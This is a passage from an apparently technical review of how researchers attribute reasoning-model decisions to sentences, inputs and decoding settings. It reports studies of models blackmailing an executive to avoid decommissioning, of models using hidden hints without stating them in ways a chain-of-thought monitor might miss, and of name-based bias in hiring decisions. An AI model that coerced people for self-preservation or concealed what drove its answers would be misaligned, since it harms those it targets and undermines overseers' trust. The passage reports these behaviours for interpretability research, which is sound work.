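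For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues took 20 trajectories that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences that stated a survival goal were the easiest to remove, and did not reappear after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their importance on the stricter measure was only 0.001 to 0.003 nats, lower than that of planning sentences. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.003 nats can change the probability of any outcome by at most 4 percentage points. Inserting survival statements into the reasoning also had almost no effect on blackmail rates.

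They conclude that these statements look more like rationalizations than causes. The selection problem probably doesn't undermine that conclusion, because dropping the continuations that return to an idea would usually exaggerate the idea's importance. But it does weaken the result for plans. If the removed idea is to threaten Kyle, continuations that never mention it are very unlikely to end in a threat, so the measure will be high almost by definition. The ordinary measure has less of this problem, and it gave similar scores to all kinds of sentence.

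The finding also covers fewer sentences than "self-preservation" might suggest. "The board has decided to decommission me at 5pm today" is labeled as a sentence about urgency, although a concern for survival could have prompted it. Explicit statements of the goal made little difference in the experiment, but the goal could still have influenced which facts the model noticed and which plans it considered.

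### Handwritten and resampled edits

A researcher can also insert a sentence, rather than remove one, and see whether the model's reasoning changes direction. Many researchers have written the inserted sentence themselves. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have produced the sentence at that point. Their on-policy alternative is to sample many possible next sentences from the model and keep those that express the desired meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

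They compared the two in the blackmail scenario and one about whistleblowing. Off-policy edits mostly changed the final outcome very little, whether the sentence came from a person, from another model or from the same model in a different context. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing completely. The next table shows how often the model changed its plan immediately after the insertion, with results for maths problems as well:

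| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

The immediate differences in the blackmail scenario are small. Handwritten sentences changed the plan most often in maths, where Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections depend less on context.

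They attribute the weakness of off-policy edits to the model treating the inserted text as out of place and then ignoring or overwriting it. But where a sentence came from can't matter in itself, because given the same earlier text and the same inserted sentence, the model computes the same probabilities whether a person typed the sentence or the sampler drew it. The methods must therefore differ in which sentences they supply.

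Their examples support this reading. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model carried on as before. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", raised a doubt about a particular claim, a guess that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. In one continuation, the model dropped the idea and considered writing to the board. The weak effect of the handwritten sentence is real, but it doesn't show that doubt makes no difference to the model.

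### Hints that never appear in the reasoning

Models sometimes use information without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues gave the Qwen model from *Thought Anchors* multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and selected 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one run in which the model gave the hinted answer without ever mentioning the hint.

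They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that trajectory, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations at each length. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the rise. The model also wrote "Wait", which often signals that it is about to reconsider, 30% less often when it had seen the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices, so a monitor looking for one false statement might not find any.

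The rise alone doesn't show the hint's influence. Every selected trajectory ends in the hinted answer, so the share of continuations with that answer has to approach 100% by the end. The same would happen for an unhinted trajectory that made the same mistake. Comparing the two kinds of trajectory would show how much of the rise comes from the hint. The gradual shape of the rise is better evidence against the idea that one dishonest step causes the whole rise. A later replication, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, transplants the reasoning into two smaller models and finds that it influences other model families too.

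### Names on a résumé

The last case study in *Thought Branches* examines how a candidate's name affects hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé appeared under four names, suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. Macar and colleagues chose eight résumés for which the answers varied, with an average interview rate of 46%.

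Here they generated 500 trajectories for every résumé and name, but only one new continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé. A cluster's effect is the average change in the interview rate from just before its sentences to just after them. One continuation gives almost no information about a single sentence's effect, but the noise averages out over a large cluster.

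The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the interview rate by up to 7.5 points, perhaps because it distinguished an interview from a job offer. "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the rate by 5.9 points for one résumé. Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as too senior often counted against them. Yet for four of the eight résumés, "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the sentences that most increased the interview rate, by 1.0 to 1.3 points. This may be because the model had usually discussed the candidate's seniority already, so the rate had fallen before this sentence appeared.

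Sentences that favoured an interview appeared somewhat more often for the Black woman's name than for the white man's. The correlation between a cluster's effect and this difference in frequency was 0.25. Macar and colleagues also estimate that the sentences account for 77.5% of the name's total effect on the decision.

This second figure may be too high because it comes from a regression, without resampling, that records only whether each kind of sentence appeared in a trajectory. The paper itself gives the example of "Therefore, the answer is no", which goes with a refusal 99% of the time but has almost no effect on the outcome, because the earlier reasoning has already determined it. A regression can still count such a sentence as carrying the influence of the name. The result was also statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. It supports the view that much of the bias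 passes through the written reasoning, but it doesn't establish the precise percentage.

### Where resampling can mislead

The result of the comparison depends heavily on how the program decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In both *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches*, a pair counts as different if its embedding similarity is below the median for the dataset, so half of the pairs count as different whatever they mean. Embeddings can also place a sentence close to its negation. If "The applicant can afford this loan" counted as similar to the original sentence, the comparison would leave out the most informative alternative.

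Resampling needs variation, so researchers select problems with mixed results, and the blackmail study started only from trajectories that ended in blackmail. Findings about which sentences matter may not carry over to prompts that nearly always lead to the same answer. If an assistant refuses an application 99% of the time, almost every sentence in its reasoning would look unimportant, even though the applicant might need an explanation just as much.

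A token limit on continuations can also distort the results, since a model may start to succeed at a later cut simply because the rest of the solution now fits. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested for this with two small models and 89 maths problems. At each cut, the model had 1,024 tokens to finish its reasoning. Bulut compared its success with that of fresh attempts that had as many tokens as the earlier reasoning and the continuation together. To count as a real breakthrough, the existing reasoning had to beat a fresh start by at least 50 points, and a 4,096-token restart had to fall short. Only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem met both conditions. Continuing still did better than starting again in all nine exact comparisons involving long stretches of reasoning, but a larger budget for fresh attempts usually closed the gap.

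Resampling also takes a lot of compute. A trajectory with 144 sentences requires about 14,400 continuations, or some 30 million tokens if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. The original token-level analysis used about a million tokens per response, but those responses were much shorter. Macar and colleagues recommend the method for investigations after the fact rather than live monitoring.

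Finally, a sentence with no measured effect may still express something that drives the decision, because reasoning is often redundant. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removed or replaced single steps and found that the model could often recover the answer from the other steps. Two sentences can each score zero even though removing both would change the outcome, as can two lines of an application that report the same missed payment.

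The decision may also exist in the network before it appears in the text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes use a model's activations to predict, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read final answers from activations well before the text revealed them, especially on easy factual questions. Removing every sentence about survival therefore wouldn't remove a survival goal held in the activations. For this reason, Macar and colleagues accept that their blackmail result isn't conclusive. They argue that in complex situations a model has to write down its goals to act on them. This is plausible, but the blackmail experiment didn't test it.

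### Mapping many trajectories at once

Most of these methods start from one trajectory and examine variations on it, so the result depends on which trajectory the researcher picked. An alternative is to generate many complete trajectories and look for recurring lines of reasoning.

*Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) plots reasoning trajectories in two dimensions. It describes each partial trajectory by its distances from the possible answers, then places it on the plot using t-SNE, a technique that keeps similar points close together. The plot shows where successful and unsuccessful runs tend to go. Because the method never changes a trajectory, it can't show which step caused a run to go in a particular direction.

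*SliceGraph* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) builds its map from the network's activations. The method divides each run into slices of 256 tokens and records the most active neurons in each slice. It links two slices if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, measured by how much their sets of neurons overlap. It treats each group of closely linked slices as a shared stage of reasoning, and runs that pass through similar stages as a family.

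The main test ran each of three models 64 times on each of 318 maths and science problems. In 85.5% of the 954 model-problem pairs, runs that reached the same correct answer split into more than one family. Human annotators agreed that runs in the same family used the same strategy in 94.4% of the cases they could decide. But when two runs came from different families, the annotators saw different strategies only 47.6% of the time. Many of the "different routes" are therefore differences in the network's activity that a reader would not consider different strategies.

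When Chen and colleagues used text embeddings instead of neurons, only 21 of the 954 maps had a usable structure. Those embeddings covered long slices rather than sentences, so the failure doesn't directly apply to *Thought Branches*, but it is another reason to check results that depend on text similarity. The activation map, however, requires access to the model's internals.

A map of the loan assistant's runs could separate refusals based on missed payments from those based on low income. The answer distribution combines both into a single refusal rate of 0.4, and self-consistency also loses the distinction because it counts only the final answers.

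## How temperature, truncation and voting change what needs explaining

If an assistant's refusal rate for a loan application is 0.4, the applicant's outcome depends on how the bank's system uses the assistant. The system might act on one sampled response, take the most probable token at every step, or run the assistant many times and count the answers. This is the main reason to explain the decoding policy. The same model can treat the same applicant differently under each policy, and different facts in the application can determine the outcome.

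Suppose the assistant's first token determines where its reasoning starts. It starts with the applicant's missed payments with probability 0.4, their income with probability 0.35, and their job history with probability 0.25. Starting with missed payments always leads to refusal, and the other two always lead to approval. A single sample therefore results in refusal 40% of the time. Greedy decoding picks the most likely first token, so it always results in refusal. A majority vote over 101 samples results in approval about 98% of the time. The weights and the application are the same in all three cases, so nothing inside the network can explain why the decisions differ.

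Decoding and voting also change how much influence a line in the application has. Suppose that removing the line about missed payments changes the probabilities of the three openings to 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35. A single sample would then be a refusal 20% of the time, and greedy decoding would never produce one. At a bank that uses greedy decoding, the line determines whether the applicant is refused. At a bank that takes a vote of 101, it changes the refusal rate by about two percentage points. It would be wrong to tell an applicant at either bank that the line raised their risk of refusal by 20 points.

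Attribution methods often don't account for the decoding policy. For example, the scores that Shilpika and colleagues compute depend only on the model's own probabilities, so the same text gets the same scores whether greedy decoding or top-p sampling produced it.

### Attribution under temperature

To include the temperature in the score, we can calculate how a small change in some feature of the input, or in an activation inside the network, affects the log-probability of a token $a$. At temperature $T$, that log-probability is

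$$\log p_T(a) = \frac{z_a}{T} - \log \sum_v \exp(z_v/T).$$

Let $d_v$ be the rate at which the logit of token $v$ changes as the feature increases. Differentiating gives the feature's gradient score:

$$s_T(a) = \frac{1}{T}\Bigl(d_a - \sum_v p_T(v)\, d_v\Bigr).$$

The score compares a feature's effect on the chosen token with its average effect on all tokens. Temperature can change how features rank because this average is weighted by the token probabilities at temperature $T$. The score is also divided by $T$, but this rescales every feature equally and doesn't affect the ranking.

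Suppose tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ have logits 2, 1 and 0. One feature lowers the logit of $b$, with gradients (0, −1, 0). Another lowers the logit of $c$ more strongly, with gradients (0, 0, −2.5). Both therefore make $a$ more likely.

| | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of $b$ | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Probability of $c$ | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Score of the feature that lowers $b$ | 0.23 | 0.19 |
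| Score of the feature that lowers $c$ | 0.08 | 0.25 |

At the lower temperature, $c$ has almost no probability, so weakening it barely raises the probability of $a$. At the higher temperature, $c$ is probable enough that the feature that weakens it ranks first. The ranking changes at a temperature of about 1.09, so which feature did most to produce $a$ depends on the temperature.

The problem disappears if the question is why the model chose $a$ rather than $b$. The sum over all tokens cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, which leaves

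$$\log \frac{p_T(a)}{p_T(b)} = \frac{z_a - z_b}{T}.$$

A feature's score for this contrast is $(d_a - d_b)/T$. The feature that lowers $b$ scores 2 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.67 at $T = 1.5$, and the feature that lowers $c$ scores zero at both. Changing the temperature multiplies all the scores by the same number, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The contrast therefore suits a developer who wants to study the model rather than the settings.

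However, the cancellation works only when the two tokens are candidates for the same position after the same text. Once a refusal letter and an approval letter diverge, each later token has its own sum over the vocabulary, and those sums don't cancel. The scores for "this letter rather than that one" can therefore still change rank with temperature.

The prompt may also affect the temperature. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes methods that set the temperature separately for each example or even each token. If the temperature rises at a rate $T'$ as a feature increases, the feature's score gains an extra term,

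$$-\frac{T'\,(z_a - \bar z)}{T^2},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit under $p_T$. In the three-token example at $T = 1$, suppose an instruction leaves every logit unchanged but makes the system raise the temperature to 1.1. The log-probability of $a$ falls by about 0.04. An attribution method that looked only at the logits would give that instruction no credit or blame.

### Truncation and undefined scores

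Temperature never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, but truncation does, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

If a feature affects only a token that truncation removes, its score falls to zero. At $T = 1$, the three tokens above have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Top-p truncation at 0.9 keeps $a$ and $b$ and removes $c$. The score of the feature that lowers $c$ falls from 0.23 to zero, while the other feature's score rises from 0.24 to 0.27.

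A score of zero can be misleading here. A reduction of only 0.05 in the feature that lowers $c$ raises $c$'s probability just enough to bring it back into the set, and the probability of $a$ suddenly drops from 0.73 to 0.66. A gradient measures the slope at one point, so it does not reflect a jump nearby.

Truncation can also leave a log-probability undefined. Suppose the loan decision is a single token and the bank uses top-p sampling at 0.8. With the line, approval has a probability of 0.6, which is below the cutoff, so the sampler keeps both options and refuses 40% of the time. Without the line, approval reaches 0.8, so the sampler removes refusal. Truncation therefore doubles the line's effect on the refusal rate from 0.20 to 0.40, and the line's log-ratio score becomes log(0.4/0), which has no finite value.

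An infinite score is reasonable in one sense, since the system couldn't have refused without the line. But if two lines both have infinite scores, a developer can't rank them or average them with other scores. Using differences in probability avoids this problem. So does using the untruncated probabilities, but the scores then describe a policy the bank doesn't use. Rescoring a stored response under a stricter threshold can be worse, because if the threshold excludes the response both with and without the line, the score is the difference between two undefined numbers.

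### Voting as a sum over reasoning paths

Self-consistency takes the decision away from any single run. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it as a replacement for greedy decoding. They treated the reasoning as an intermediate step whose wording doesn't matter for the final answer. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it, and the method uses $m$ samples to estimate which answer has the largest sum:

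$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if sample $i$ gives answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability of its full text gave only 59.9%. This is unsurprising because likely texts already come up more often in the sample, so weighting counts their likelihood twice. Weighting by the average probability per token gave 74.1%, close to the result for equal votes, because the averages were nearly the same for every sample.

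As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the most common answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly this happens. If there are $n$ possible answers, and the most common one leads the runner-up by $\gamma$ in probability, a vote of $K$ samples returns it with probability at least

$$1 - (n-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

The loan assistant's margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the bound guarantees that a vote of 101 samples approves the loan at least 87% of the time. The true figure is about 98%.

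More votes make the leading answer win more reliably, whether or not it is correct. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) points out that repeated samples from one model can't change which answer leads; only a different mix of models can. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude that voting can't raise accuracy above the share of problems whose most common answer is right. They suggest that a vote settles within a few dozen samples, but close cases take longer. With a margin of 0.2, a vote over 31 samples still refuses the applicant about 13% of the time.

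### How much voting matters now

The gains from voting are smaller for stronger models. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 98% with one sample to 99.6% with 15. On 250 questions that require facts from several documents, using 20 samples raised the smaller Flash-Lite model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or one question. Loo used a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes directly. The problems were also too easy to show how much voting can help on hard ones.

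On hard problems, voting can raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave 198 graduate-level science questions to two small models and sampled 64 answers to each question. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those where the model's most common answer was wrong.

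Agreement may also be weaker evidence of correctness in models that reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. So samples may agree unanimously just because they share an error. But reasoning reduced the number of problems the models got wrong, so voting didn't become less useful overall.

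Many recent variants of voting give some votes more weight than others or stop sampling early. *ParaTempo* (2026), for example, adds up the samples' confidence scores instead of counting votes, and stops when one answer has enough support. The evidence for weighting is mixed. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and none beat plain voting after correction for multiple tests. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

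Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, show why weighting votes often doesn't change the winning answer. If four of five samples give the same wrong answer with a weight of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a weight of 2, the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2. Their method reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a plain vote of 256 samples, and used 17.6% as many tokens. It saves tokens by using the model's certainty early in its responses to decide how many samples each question needs. The gain from weighting depended on the model.

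With such methods, an input can also affect the decision by changing the number of samples. If a line in the application makes the assistant more certain at the start, the system may take fewer samples, and a vote over fewer samples is more likely to go against the assistant's most probable answer.

### One line under eight policies

The next table compares the effect of removing the line under different policies. It assumes the decision is a single token. The two kinds of voting would give the same results even if the assistant reasoned first, because they depend only on the probabilities of the final answers. The early-stopping rule simplifies one from *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026).

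| Policy | Refusal rate with the line | Refusal rate without it | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One sample, temperature 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| One sample, temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One sample, temperature 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| One sample, top-p 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Vote of 5 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Batches of 3 until one is unanimous | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
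| Vote of 101 | 0.02 | Almost 0 | 0.02 |

Voting over five responses has nearly the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5, because both favour the leading answer. The line's effect is largest with five votes and shrinks with more, because the applicant is then almost always approved with or without the line.

The log ratio, by contrast, rises from 0.69 for one sample to about 22 for a vote of 101, because the vote almost never refuses without the line. So under the vote, the line has little effect on how many people the bank refuses, but nearly every refusal depends on it. The developer would care more about the number of refusals, while a refused applicant would care more that the refusal almost certainly depended on the line.

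Voting can also increase a line's effect. Suppose another applicant's refusal probability is 0.55 with a line and 0.45 without it. The line raises the probability of refusal by 0.10 for one sample, about 0.69 for a majority vote of 101 samples, and 1 for greedy decoding. The effect grows because the line changes which answer is more likely. A bank that tested the line with single samples would find half as large an effect for this applicant as for the first, although under its voting policy the effect is far larger for this one.

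### What explains a vote

Suppose the bank runs the model five times and takes the majority decision, and three runs refuse the applicant while two approve. The stated reason is missed payments in two of the refusals and low income in the third. The bank could explain the decision by citing one of the three refusals, all three, or the margin of the vote.

Showing the applicant one winning run is the simplest option, but the choice of run is arbitrary. A letter based on the third refusal would mention only income, although most of the refusals were about missed payments. A single run also doesn't show how close the vote was, because even a run that lost would look certain. Bahuguna found that when a sample disagreed with the most common answer, probability was usually just as concentrated on the sample's own answer. The median gap between its chosen answer letter and the next best was at least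 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one.

Reporting all the winning runs avoids the arbitrary choice but can include too much. The same problem arises in explaining random forests, which classify a case by a majority vote of many decision trees. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three trees identify a type of orchid. Combining the conditions from all the winning trees gives fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and a growth habit called sympodial. But fragrance and sympodial growth alone guarantee the result.

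Audemard and colleagues also define a "majoritary reason", a set of facts that is enough to secure the votes of more than half the trees and from which no fact can be dropped. It may include facts that aren't needed for the majority, but it is much easier to compute than a minimal set for the whole forest. For the loan, the equivalent set would keep at least three of the five runs at refusal, whatever else in the application changes. But while the trees in a forest stay the same from one case to the next, the assistant's five runs depend on random draws, so the bank would have to replay them with the same noise, and the result would apply only to those five runs.

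The winning margin shows how much the result depended on each run. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a vote's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change for this one to become decisive. Each vote for the winner has a responsibility of 1/6 in an election won by 11 votes to 0, and 1 in an election won by 6 to 5.

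The margin also affects how likely it is that the line made the difference. In the earlier Gumbel-max example, half of all refusals became approvals when the line was removed and the noise stayed the same, and no approval became a refusal. Applying this to each of the five runs gives the following figures for applicants whom the vote refuses:

| Votes to refuse and approve | Share of refused applicants | Responsibility of each refusing run | Chance that removing the line reverses the decision |
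|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 73% | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1 | 24% | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 5 to 0 | 3% | 1/3 | 0.50 |

Overall, removing the line would reverse 82% of these refusals, compared with 50% when the bank uses a single sample. In most cases the five runs refuse by a narrow margin, so losing one refusal is enough to change the result. Both percentages depend on the Gumbel-max rule.

The applicant can't tell from the margin alone what to correct, so the bank also needs the reasons given in the winning runs. The margin and the reasons together show which corrections would have changed the decision. In the 3-to-2 vote, resolving the concern about income would have turned one refusal into an approval and reversed the decision. If the vote had been 5 to 0, with three refusals about payments and two about income, resolving only the concern about income would still have left three refusals. This assumes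 that each run would have approved the applicant without its stated concern. The bank should test that assumption rather than infer it from the text.

Some systems combine samples without voting. The agent in *KARL* (2026) answers open-ended questions, where few responses match exactly. The model reads all the candidate answers and writes a new one. On one benchmark with five candidates, the new answer was better than every candidate 23.7% of the time. In those cases, none of the candidate runs contains the answer the user received. An explanation would also have to cover the final step, which is another model run with its own prompt and possibly its own random draws.

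### How other people's requests can change an answer

Setting the temperature to zero removes the intended randomness, but some randomness often remains. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes sending a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

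The differences start with rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. Horace He showed that a server returns the same outputs when it receives exactly the same set of requests, so the main cause can't be parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed.

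To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch varies with demand and affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. He rewrote the relevant routines so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of these routines and 26 seconds with the usual ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on this work.

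Comparing texts shows only the cases where rounding changed a token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities directly. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on questions from a general-knowledge test, repeating each setting 50 times with different questions in the rest of the batch. Most probabilities hardly changed. The variation was much larger for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and it grew with batch size. Results were similar across the four models and four types of processor.

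In a softmax over two options, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes an option's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a probability of 0.4 changes by about 0.024, but a probability of 0.99 changes by only about 0.001.

Fu and colleagues also point out that rounding, unlike temperature, can change which of two tokens is more probable. Rounding therefore matters most for greedy decoding when the probabilities are close. If rounding moves the probability of refusal from 0.40 to 0.42, a bank that samples will refuse slightly more often, while one that uses greedy decoding will still approve. But if refusal has a probability of 0.495 and approval 0.505, a small rounding difference can turn a greedy approval into a refusal. A full explanation of that refusal would have to include how many other people were using the server, since that can affect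 rounding. A bank that chose greedy decoding to avoid arbitrary decisions would still make some, and it couldn't trace them without a record of how it served each request.

Batching is therefore part of the decoding policy in practice, though it isn't one of the usual settings. Fu and colleagues tested models on one processor at a time. Larger models run on several, which may add more variation.

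### Stating several answers in one response

A developer can also train a model to write out several possible answers, so the user doesn't see only one sampled answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. In one version, the model gives a confidence for each answer. Its reward in training rises with the number of correct answers and falls with the squared error of the confidences. In a medical example, the model listed tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30.

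The researchers compared lists of three diagnoses from a model trained this way, without confidences, with three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. The lists scored higher for correct diagnoses per set (0.79 versus 0.62) and used fewer tokens (677 versus 1,191). However, the first diagnosis on the list was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a randomly chosen sample from the other model.

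Training pushes the stated confidence of 0.40 for tuberculosis towards the probability that the diagnosis is correct, which differs from the probability in the output distribution that the model would give that diagnosis if asked for a single answer. The list is also sampled, so another run could contain different diagnoses or numbers. If the loan assistant wrote "refuse: 0.4, approve: 0.6", the applicant would see that the case was uncertain, but the bank would still need to explain why the assistant produced those numbers and what rule turned them into a decision.

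### Are the settings trivial?

Many researchers would say that decoding settings and voting matter little compared with the model. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) says that temperature "does not change what the model knows", only how decoding explores the distribution. On this view, an explanation of the logits is the real explanation, because the remaining steps are arithmetic. For example, anyone who has the logits for a token can calculate its probability at any temperature.

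Some evidence supports this. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tested attribution methods at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.9 and with different truncation and repetition settings. Its three measures of attribution quality typically changed by 2% to 5% for existing methods and by less than 1% for HETA. But a method can score equally well at two temperatures while giving different rankings at each, just as each ranking in the three-token example is correct for its own temperature. The paper credits HETA's stability to separating attribution from the decoding settings. This separation is useful for studying a model, but it leaves out the part of the system that the settings control.

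The arithmetic is simple only for one token, because in a long response the settings also affect which logits the model computes later. In the example with three openings, greedy decoding and sampling start from the same logits, but greedy decoding always reaches the reasoning about missed payments, while a single sample reaches it only 40% of the time. There is also no single best policy that everyone could assume. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* cites a comparison in which the performance of decoding methods depended strongly on the task, the model's size and how developers had trained and compressed it.

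The objection is most convincing for a developer who wants to know why the model associates missed payments with refusal. Contrasts between tokens give the same ranking at every temperature, so the developer can ignore temperature when studying one choice. The objection is much less convincing for an applicant whom one bank refuses and another approves when both run the same model on the same application. The weights are identical, so the different decisions may come from the banks' settings.

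If removing a line leaves the probability of every response unchanged, it also leaves the bank's refusal rate unchanged under any fixed temperature, truncation threshold and number of votes.

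## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is sampled?

If the loan assistant refused an application in 99 runs out of 100, one run would give the bank nearly the same result as a hundred votes. The reasoning in any single run would explain little, because the contents of the application would already account for the refusal. If the refusal rate were 40%, the application would not settle the decision, so something that happened during the run must have determined it. People who explain an answer by the prompt and people who explain it by the trajectory disagree partly because they assume different cases are typical.

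Let $V_t$ be the probability, after $t$ steps of reasoning, that a run will end in the answer it did in fact give. This probability is 1 once the run is over, so the changes along the way add up to

$$\sum_t (V_t - V_{t-1}) = 1 - V_0.$$

If the refusal was 40% likely at the start, the reasoning steps together raise its probability by 60 percentage points, but if it was 99% likely, they raise it by only one point, though a mistake and its correction may cancel out along the way.

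Averaged over many runs, the squared step-by-step changes in the probability of refusal add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the refusal rate at the start. This total is 0.24 for a rate of 0.4 and only 0.01 for a rate of 0.99. In the earlier example, the assistant's conclusion about whether the applicant can afford the loan moves the refusal rate to either 0.95 or 0.033. That one sentence accounts for 0.20 of the 0.24, so it resolves most of the uncertainty about the decision. Researchers can measure whether, and how often, real reasoning contains sentences like this.

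### The advantage of a step

Du and colleagues measure these changes in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They measure the importance of a step by its advantage, the before-and-after difference described earlier:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability that a continuation of the text so far, $s$, ends in a given answer, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after step $a$ is added. In most of the results, this answer is the one the original run reached, whether right or wrong.

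They took 30 problems from each of six maths benchmarks and sampled 10 responses to each problem from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models have an optional thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. The researchers turned it off for most of the tests, but also ran the smallest model with it on for three of the benchmarks. They split each response into steps at the blank lines and sampled 50 continuations from every step.

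Fifty continuations per step are too few to judge each step separately. A standard test would reliably detect a difference in probability between two neighbouring steps only if it were at least about 0.28, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations per step. The researchers therefore pool results from neighbouring steps. An algorithm called PELT divides the run into stretches where the probability stays roughly level, and a boundary between two stretches marks a step that may have changed it. They call that step "consequential" if the change is at least 95% likely to be larger than 0.1 and can be located at exactly one step.

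To check the method, they chose consequential steps using half of the continuations and tested them on the other half, where 97% to 99% passed again. When they instead compared each pair of neighbouring steps separately, only 10% to 36% of the chosen steps passed.

In one run on a geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking steps. After the first, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", the probability of its eventual answer, which was correct, did not change. Later it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", which led it to find a sign error, and the probability of that answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

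Consequential steps are rare, making up about 2% of the smallest model's steps without thinking mode and about 0.5% with it. But nearly every response to the hardest contest problems had at least one, while responses to easier problems were less likely to. The method is less reliable when the probability rises gradually. In simulations with a steady rise over five steps, it wrongly attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time. Between 4% and 13% of the real responses showed signs of such a rise, with the highest share in thinking mode.

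A step can also be essential and still have an advantage near zero. If the model almost always writes it, the continuations sampled from just before the step nearly all contain it too. The researchers prove that the difference between runs with the step and runs without it is

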